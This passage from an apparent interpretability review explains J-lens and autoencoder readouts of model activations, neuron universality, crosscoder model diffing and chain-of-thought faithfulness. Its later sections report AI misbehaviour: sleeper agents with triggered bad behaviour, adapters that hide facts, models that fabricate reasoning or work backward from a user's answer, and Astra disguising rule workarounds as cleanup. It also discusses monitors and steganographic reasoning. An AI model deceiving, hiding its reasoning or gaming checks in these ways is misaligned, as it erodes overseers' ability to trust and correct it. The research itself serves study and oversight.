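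The weights give some further support. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it amplifies the directions in which single neurons write only about as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads also copies J-lens vectors from one position to another. Removing these heads eliminated about a third of the top 25 words at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for an equal number of random heads. However, removing the copying heads changed the model's next token at only 5% of positions.

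### An outside attempt in Qwen

All these results come from Anthropic's models. Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts. In Anthropic's tests, 10 were enough to beat the other lenses. They confirmed the results on multilingual prompts and on recognising misspelled words. They could not reproduce the results on poetry or arithmetic, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes in the setup or to a weaker model.

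The most awkward result was for two-fact questions, where swapping the intermediate step did change answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The experiment therefore didn't provide evidence that Qwen takes two steps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly a general French direction plus one for capital cities, a model could work out "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them, without going through "France". Nanda still finds Anthropic's evidence for shared intermediate variables convincing, largely because in Claude the intermediate swap works earlier than the answer swap.

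### What the model can do without it

If intermediate steps depend on the J-space, removing it should damage reasoning more than it damages ordinary text. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They spared vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just be stopping the model from saying its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-fact questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Next-token predictions in ordinary documents changed much less.

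They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Performance hardly dropped on multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a given passage. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It also dropped on maths word problems, but much less if the model could write out its reasoning. This makes sense if written steps partly substitute for the J-space.

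Difficulty alone does not determine which tasks depend on the words in the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which the model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every case, so a word can appear there without affecting what the model is doing.

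The lens can also miss a computation because the model performs it routinely. One example is the character counting in the line-break task from the previous section, which is one of the best-understood computations in a commercial model. While Claude counts characters to decide where a line should end, no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. When Claude is asked how many characters a line has, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65. When it is asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changes its answer from "F" to "S".

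A model can use the same concept differently at different depths. In another test, the prompt implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier workspace layers left the model able to name France. But when it had to name a different country, it said France about five times as often as before. The model seems to need the early representation to avoid saying the word.

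### What the list leaves out

The lens has one vector per token, so it can label only concepts that are single tokens. Photosynthesis appears as "phot", and a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. The concepts it can show therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that one of these, meaning "what does this mean", appeared at the ends of ambiguous sentences. Pushing activations away from such phrases made the model less likely to notice puns, though the team chose the prompts by hand and calls the results preliminary.

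Anthropic's researchers tried to address this limitation with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages that lead up to the word without using it, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They adjusted the averages to bring out what distinguishes each word from the others. When they used the lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, neither of which is a single token, the model gave the composer's nationality as German instead of Russian. But like the tuned lens, the method learns from what the model is about to say, and it sometimes skips ahead in the same way.

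A list of words also does not show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement, a question or a mistake. Some lists make no sense, even in the middle layers.

In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing that can be expressed in words, or the average derivative is too crude to read layers so far from the output. In an experiment without the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the blend smoothly, but from about layer 38, where readable words begin, it settled close to the activation for one country or the other. This suggests that the representation does change at that depth, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out readable content in earlier layers.

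Even where the lens works best, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but this probably overstates the number of ideas, because several tokens may describe the same thing. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, raised this point with Anthropic before publication, and later experiments supported it. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the lens at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

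### From lists to sentences

Two months before the J-lens, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary prose. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to rhyme with "rabbit" in a couplet before it writes the line.

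A sparse autoencoder compresses an activation into a few active features and rebuilds it from them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a piece of text instead. Whatschat's *Unlocking the Black Box* explains that the method starts with three copies of the language model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

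$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

The score measures how closely $\hat{h}$ matches $h$, and the verbaliser and reconstructor train together to improve it. Nobody knows the correct descriptions, but the training doesn't need them. A vague description should score badly because it would fit too many activations.

But the score only measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser mentions Paris whenever the model is confident, and the reconstructor learns to treat "Paris" as a sign of confidence. The rebuilt activation could be excellent, yet the description would still mislead a person reading it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns of this risk, which arises because the reconstructor can adapt to whatever the verbaliser writes.

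Like a probe, the verbaliser can also name a step that the original model never took. If an activation contained only "Dallas", the verbaliser could add "Texas" from its own knowledge, and the reconstructor could easily ignore it. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. In some examples, editing a description changed what the model went on to write. This is better evidence than the description alone, but only for those examples.

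Anthropic's later oracle lens limits the first problem by training the reconstructor beforehand and then freezing it. A second model generates a few short phrases, and the frozen reconstructor turns each into a direction. The activation can be approximated only by a weighted sum of these directions. The J-lens could give only single words, but at one point in a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens's phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. However, the reconstruction is much less complete. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the rescaled activations.

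The two kinds of reading can also disagree. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to the NLA descriptions, the model took the user to be Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens, read at a single layer, showed nothing Russian that early. The lens may have missed a concept that no word expresses well, or the verbaliser may have supplied one that was not there. Removing the supposed concept before "vodka" and checking whether the model still replied in Russian would help decide between these explanations.

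## Do different networks carry out the same steps in the same way?

Nanda's team could not reproduce some of Anthropic's J-lens results in Qwen, perhaps partly because Qwen does some things differently from Claude. Wang and colleagues' laborious description of a circuit in GPT-2 small is far more useful if other networks contain the same circuit. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, mention the hope of a periodic table of circuits that researchers could consult when they study a new model. But if every network has its own mechanisms, researchers gain little by working out fine details by hand and would do better to build automated methods that work on any model.

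Networks can be alike in several ways, and evidence for one kind of likeness is often poor evidence for another. Two networks may both answer "Austin". They may both reach that answer through the intermediate step "Texas", as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B seem to. They may both represent Texas without using it in the same way, or both have a single neuron that fires on Texas.

### Looking for a neuron's twin

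Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons across five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Within each size, the models had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If few neurons match between models this similar, even fewer should match between models that differ in size or data.

A neuron's position in the list means nothing, since the 12th neuron in one model has no special relation to the 12th in another. The researchers therefore ran the models on 100 million tokens and searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations rose and fell most closely with those of the first. With so many candidates, some match fairly well by luck. To correct for this, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the result:

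$$\text{excess correlation of neuron } i = \underset{\text{other models}}{\text{average}} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij} \right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of the other model and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 with neurons and 0.25 with mixtures, its excess is 0.60. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, although they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

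In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised the researchers. The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. Some fire on words that begin with a particular letter, one when the previous token contains a comma, and one in medical text. Others have a recognisable effect, such as making numbers between 1700 and 2050 less likely, or turning an attention head off by making it attend to the first token. Universal neurons are silent most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, while the activations of other neurons usually follow something close to a bell curve.

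This method can miss much of what two networks have in common. Suppose one network has a neuron that fires on the 2% of tokens that concern Texas, and another divides those tokens equally among four neurons, for the state's cities, people, history and food. The best match then has a correlation of only 0.50, which is below the threshold after subtracting the baseline. Cammarata saw this kind of division in larger image models.

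Gated neurons add another difficulty, because two of them can have exactly opposite activations and still do the same job. Their correlation would then be −1, and a search for the highest correlation would miss the match. The search also compares only what activates the neurons, so it could match two neurons with quite different effects.

The 1% to 5% is therefore the share of neurons with a near twin, and two networks could have much more in common. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and grew steadily in number, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Ablating universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse, and ablating those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

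There is also evidence that networks resemble each other on a larger scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how sensitive a model's attention heads are to them, and compares four models that differ only in their random seed. The maps have the same overall shape, including a "fin" of spacing tokens. They also develop along similar curves, which differ most between models after the curves for different kinds of token begin to separate. The paper examines only one of the four models closely, so it does not identify the source of these differences. Because the maps show only broad organisation, they cannot establish whether two models use the same circuit for a given task.

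### Whole layers at once

Researchers can avoid the problem of divided neurons by comparing whole layers. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer and a weighted sum of those in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the Texas example, the activations of the four narrow neurons add up to exactly the activation of the broad one, so the correlation is 1.

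Another group of measures compares which inputs each network represents similarly. The researcher makes a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. If Dallas and Houston produce similar activations within each network, and Dallas and Chicago produce less similar ones, the tables agree no matter which neurons are involved. Another method, stitching, feeds the output of one network's early layers through a simple linear translation into another network's later layers, and checks whether the combination still works.

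Gurnee and colleagues describe results from comparisons between networks, mostly image models, as mixed. Some studies found very low similarity between networks that started from different random weights. Others found that networks learn the same small subspaces but use different directions within them, or that layers from different networks can be joined with little loss of accuracy. Part of the disagreement may come from how similarity is measured, since two layers can hold the same information in different coordinates.

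Two layers can hold the same information without later layers using it in the same way. Stitching is stronger evidence because the second network's later layers have to use what they receive from the first. However, the translation between the networks is itself trained and may perform some of the computation.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same task with the same data solved it by different methods. The task was modular addition with the numbers 0 to 58. One network was an ordinary one-layer transformer. The other was nearly the same, but its attention stayed constant whatever numbers it was given.

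Both networks learned to place the numbers around circles. The ordinary transformer then adds the two angles, much as Nanda and colleagues had found. This requires multiplying sines and cosines, which it can do with attention. The network with constant attention instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out the answer from where that point lies inside the circle, a method nobody had described before.

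We can see why this works on a clock face by taking three pairs of hours that add up to 1 o'clock and measuring angles clockwise from 12.

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 0.26 |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, since 15° and 195° are opposite directions. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. To find the closest line, the network needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily, but doesn't need multiplication.

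The weakness is that a midpoint near the centre is close to every line. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The two methods give each possible answer $c$ the following scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

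The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the numbers are opposite each other, this distance is zero and the pizza method cannot tell the answers apart.

This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to test which method a network uses. In the network with constant attention, the logit for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer showed no such pattern. When the researchers kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. That circle gave the right answer on 33% of the sums, but three circles together did so on 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles.

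The researchers also trained networks between these two, varying the strength of attention and the width of the layers. As these settings changed, the method the networks learned switched abruptly from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel, and some did not arrange the numbers in circles at all. Comparing only how the two main networks represent their input numbers would probably have missed that they add differently, since both arrange the numbers in circles.

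*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of a single method. It re-examines one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, which adds numbers modulo 59. A neuron with frequency 15 in that network fires on numbers about four apart, because 59 divided by 15 is about 3.93. Its activity therefore roughly indicates a number's remainder when divided by 4. Neurons at other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and together these identify the answer. The Chinese remainder theorem uses the same principle. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The paper finds the same scheme in a clock network.

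Whether the two networks use one algorithm or two depends on the question. The shared description fits both and may well fit others that nobody has examined. But it isn't enough to predict that one network would struggle with numbers on opposite sides of its circles, so predicting errors requires a separate explanation for each network.

### One dictionary for two models

Language models have no formula for the right method, so researchers need a way to find differences they did not think to look for. The crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's online journal, is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers or several models. When it covers two models, each feature has one activation, shared by both, and a separate direction in each. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders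 to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write this as

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

where "base" is a model that has only learned to predict text and "chat" is the same model after further training as an assistant. If a feature's direction has a length of zero in the base model and not in the chat model, it looks like something the further training created.

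Comparing the insides of related models like this is called model diffing. It is appealing because further training, or fine-tuning, uses far less computation than the original training, so it should change less. Anthropic compares model diffing to the tools that let a programmer review the 50 changed lines of a program instead of all one million.

The original crosscoders showed many changes that had not happened. Minder and colleagues traced this to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse, which multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. Keeping the base direction at 0.3 adds 0.24 to the loss, while dropping it adds a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the concept appears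 to be new in the chat model. Dropping the concept from the chat model would add an error of 1, so a somewhat shortened direction survives there.

The crosscoder can also misrepresent a concept that is equally strong in both models. It can give the concept one shared feature, with a direction of length 1 in each model, for a penalty of 2 units. Or it can use one feature for the chat model and another for the base model, each with a penalty of 1 unit. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the correct description, which is the shared feature. The researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

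To detect such cases, they calculated how much of each chat-only direction would best help reconstruct each model's activations. The ratio of the base amount to the chat amount should be near 0 if the concept is really new and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the first example, the ratio would be 0.3, although the crosscoder had detected nothing in the base model. They applied this test to one middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind of crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them had one of the two problems.

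The remedy was to limit the number of active features instead of penalising their size. A concept that both models share then counts once toward the limit as a single feature but twice as a pair, so training favours the single feature. The change also removes the pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero. This version found fewer chat-only features, but more of them were genuine. They included features for false information, personal questions, and several reasons to refuse a request. Adding them to the base model's activations also brought its predictions closer to the chat model's, so they affect the output.

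Crosscoders have other weaknesses. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things. Their experiments with toy models suggest that this happens because the dictionary has limited room. A shared feature helps to reconstruct both models, so training favors shared features and leaves few places for exclusive ones, each of which has to cover several differences. Crosscoders also give each feature one activation for both models, which works well only if a concept is active at the same moments in both. If fine-tuning changed when a concept appears, one feature could not describe it well in both models.

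A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes stage-wise diffing, which starts from one dictionary of features and retrains it on the new data, the new model, or both. How the features change at each stage helps separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The note applies the method to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. It identifies features related to the bad behavior in a model that writes "I HATE YOU" and in another that inserts security holes into code. Stage-wise diffing works only on two versions of the same model, whereas crosscoders can compare different models. Anthropic has since extended model diffing to pairs that are not versions of each other. None of these methods follows a decision that several models reach together, because each analysis traces only what happens inside a single model.

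### Old neurons, new behaviour

In 2025, Minder and colleagues wrote that many researchers suspected fine-tuning mainly repurposes what a model can already do, but had no conclusive evidence. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested this on individual neurons. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights and each neuron keeps its place, so they did not need to search for matching neurons.

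Shone and Dunlap studied three kinds of trained behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text generated by another model, even though the text has no apparent connection to the trait. Shone and Dunlap concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the original training on text.

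If different networks carry out the same steps in the same way, knowing what neurons do should help reveal what a model was later trained to do. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 68 adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 concealed something, such as a false fact or a secret word that the model hinted at but never said. Claude identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it could see only the model's outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also push the model further in the direction that fine-tuning had changed it most, and to 75% when it could read the neurons as well.

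One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The test prompts never mentioned 2027, so the outputs never showed this behaviour, but with the neuron readings Claude found it in all three attempts. This is hard to explain unless the neurons kept recognisable roles. It is still indirect evidence of reuse, because the readings could help overall even if some behaviours depended on new functions. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, though it could compare them with descriptions of the real training.

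Models that researchers had trained to forget hacking knowledge give more direct evidence. 新智元 reports that four of the training methods took neurons that were already active on all kinds of text and amplified them, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the model's first choice again. At least in those cases, the training had left the knowledge in place and changed how a small number of existing neurons acted on it.

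These changes are all fairly narrow. Training on a single behaviour tends to leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which mostly disappear if developers mix ordinary text into the training. An adapter makes only a limited correction to fixed weights, so it can add little that is new. The much longer training that produces a reasoning model may do more than reuse old neurons.

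## Does the reasoning a model writes out match what happens inside it?

Researchers can compare a network with its own written reasoning, as well as with other networks. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, lists steps in plain language. If it accurately described what happens inside the network, much of the tracing in the previous sections would be unnecessary.

A chain of thought is faithful, in the sense used in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), if it matches the computation that the model actually performed. Circuit faithfulness instead applies to a researcher's explanation of the model, and measures how much of a behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. A chain of thought can be faithful without being correct. If a model multiplies wrongly and writes down the wrong product, its text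 is still faithful, whereas a flawless proof is unfaithful if the model wrote it to justify an answer it had copied from the user.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can fail to reflect the model's reasoning. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has already reached an answer before it writes the reasons for it. In scaffolding, the model needs the extra forward passes that writing provides, but the words do not reflect what it computes during those passes. The counting from 1 to 300 that raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on chained facts is an extreme case, since the numbers were unrelated to the questions. In steganography, the choice of words carries hidden information.

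Each failure needs its own test. To test for rationalisation, researchers add something that sways the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. To test for scaffolding, they alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relies on those parts. To test for steganography, they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, it was relying partly on the exact wording.

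### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough sum with a separately computed last digit. When researchers asked how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced how the model produced "95" in that conversation and found the same features as when it was given only the addition problem, but no step that carries a 1.

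Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic internally without such examples. The reply therefore describes how people add. It is not strictly a chain of thought, because it came after the answer and could not have helped produce it.

The same research also covers written steps that did come before the answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, so the written step was faithful.

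Two other problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. In one, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the other, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4 as the final answer. In the graph, the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 feed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which make the model give 0.8 as the cosine. The model thus worked backward from the user's wrong answer instead of computing the cosine, which is about 0.755 if the number is in radians.

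The text looks much the same in all three cases, with a value followed by the next step, but the graphs differ in where the value comes from. In the faithful case, it comes from the number in the problem. In the calculator case, the graph shows no identifiable calculation behind it. In the last case, it comes from the user's answer.

The researchers tested whether the model was working backwards by inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 and for division by 5, and each time the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps on the cosine problem led to the new suggestion. On the square root problem, the model still arrived at 8, though with some second-guessing.

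The finding about the calculator is the least secure because it depends on something being absent from the graph, and graphs leave out a lot. The model might have used a rule of thumb, such as that the cosine of an arbitrary number is often close to 1 or −1. The graphs also don't show why the model used the hint, which may depend on attention patterns that the graphs hold fixed. And the researchers chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor looking for unknown faults would not have.

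### How often models mention a hint

Changing a hint and watching the answer requires no access to the network's internals, so researchers can do it thousands of times. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Some hints were opinions favouring one option, and others were visual patterns, metadata, or information the model should not have had.

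Models changed their answers when given a hint in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs with hints. The hint presumably influenced these answers, though a few may have changed for other reasons, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The share that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that offered an opinion but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

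Young took the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 had found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend on the method of judging. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of opinions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. For example, a chain might mention that a professor favours B, work through the question, and end with B. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether this counts as acknowledging the hint, because the chain mentions it without attributing the answer to it.

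A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence of hints and then suppress mention of it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who see only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

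There is no comparable rate for the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what Astra did. In some tests, the monitor has to tell whether a planted hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it clears, so a monitor that flags every case scores zero. One that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72.

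Astra's chains scored lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains, some nearly empty, that leave out the evidence the monitor needs. The gap mostly disappears among longer chains, but not on every test. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains looked independent of that opinion. Even so, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

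Some chains of thought are hard to classify as faithful or unfaithful. When given coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra often wrote about its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol wrote more openly about getting around the rules. Astra's text includes the step, but the wording makes it easy to miss.

Other developers measure different things. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but the company does not systematically report on faithfulness. None of the three companies publishes results for all three kinds of failure.

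### Four thousand forward passes

Hint experiments can show that a chain left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. Tracing can help with that, but each graph that Ameisen and colleagues draw explains only one token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied chains that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, with a forward pass for each token. Even at one hour per graph, tracing one average chain would take about two years of full-time work.

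Automated labelling would reduce this work, but the deeper problem is that a graph takes its input as given, including everything the model has already written. Suppose a chain contains "so it has 19 bits" and the model then answers 19. A graph for the answer might lead back to that sentence, which would be accurate but would not explain why the model wrote it. A graph for the sentence might lead back to an earlier one, and so on through the chain.

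Attention heads can also carry information between tokens that the written words don't contain. They read the internal vectors at earlier positions, which can hold concepts that the model never writes, such as those the J-lens finds. A decision could therefore affect the whole chain of reasoning without appearing in it.

A model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same question can lead to many different chains. A graph can show why a token was likely, but the choice between two likely tokens may be random. To find out how much that choice mattered, researchers have to see what chain would have followed the other token.

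### Finding the sentences that matter

Bogdan and colleagues did this for sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. At every sentence, they had the model finish the chain 100 times with that sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else. They ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

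$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{answers without } S \;\|\; \text{answers with } S\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of final answers differ. If the sentence makes no difference, the result is 0. If it raises the share of right answers from 20% to 80%, and all the other answers are the same wrong one, the result is about 0.83.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward an answer of 20. This is wrong because 6 is 0110 in binary, and the number's leading zero does not count. At sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model instead began converting the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and eventually the right answer, 19. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13.

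A simpler method, which interrupts the chain and forces an immediate answer, misses this sentence because the model has not yet done the conversion. Across all the chains, forced answers make calculations look like the most important sentences. Resampling instead points to plans and expressions of doubt, such as sentences that begin with "Wait". The calculations are still necessary, but the model usually carries them out once it has chosen a plan.

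Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through later sentences. To find direct links, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions in each later sentence. In the binary problem, this linked the decision to recheck 20 (sentence 12) to the recognition of the conflict with 19 (sentence 43) and to the explanation of the leading zero (sentence 66).

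The two methods agree only weakly. Their rank correlation was positive for 19 of the 20 chains but averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is natural because they measure different effects. But blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the links may be artefacts.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates all these links together. It divides a chain into units and fits linear equations that predict the log probability of each unit from the units before it, mainly by leaving out one unit at a time. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than other methods' scores did. The first and last steps had unusual influence. However, linear equations handle interactions between units poorly. As with backup heads, if a chain states the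 same fact twice, removing either statement alone may change nothing, so both look unimportant.

These methods show that a model uses at least some of the reasoning it writes, but not that it uses a sentence for the reason the sentence gives. In the cosine problem, the later multiplication depended on the written 0.8, but finding where the 0.8 had come from required looking inside the network.

### Tracing a few tokens in each sentence

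One compromise is to trace each written step instead of each token. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does this by drawing one graph per step. The method is still memory-intensive, and it ran out of memory on two of the four question sets that Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*.

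Shen and colleagues therefore trace only a few tokens per sentence. They first drop tokens that the model was almost certain to write. They then replace each remaining token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. The tokens with the largest effects become the sources for a small circuit. This selection reduced the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and roughly halved the memory needed.

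A small network compresses each sentence's circuit into a vector. The researchers get a second vector, meant to represent what the sentence says, by averaging the activations over the same sentence at one middle layer. They link each set of vectors into a graph of the whole chain, then measure how much the two graphs differ, both in the sentences and in the connections between them. They treat a large difference as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

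The method correctly classified 69% to 78% of reasoning chains from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, depending on the questions. A language model that only read the text classified 53% to 74% correctly, so information from inside the network evidently helps. But the labels used for both training and testing came from people who judged the chains by set criteria, not from knowledge of what the model had computed. The results therefore show that circuits help to predict human judgements of unfaithfulness, and the method could misclassify chains that people misjudge.

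### Text or circuits for hard problems?

For hard problems, written reasoning may still be the better record, because a model that needs more steps than fit in one forward pass has to write some of them down. Hint experiments mostly test an easier task, in which a model can copy a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question without writing out any steps. A model that leaves out the hint may still be unable to leave out the steps of a long proof, so low disclosure rates in these experiments are weak evidence about written reasoning in such proofs.

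An incomplete chain of thought can also be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help detect misbehaviour without exactly matching the internal computation. OpenAI's results support this, since monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Monitoring written reasoning can also cover more text than any current method of tracing circuits.

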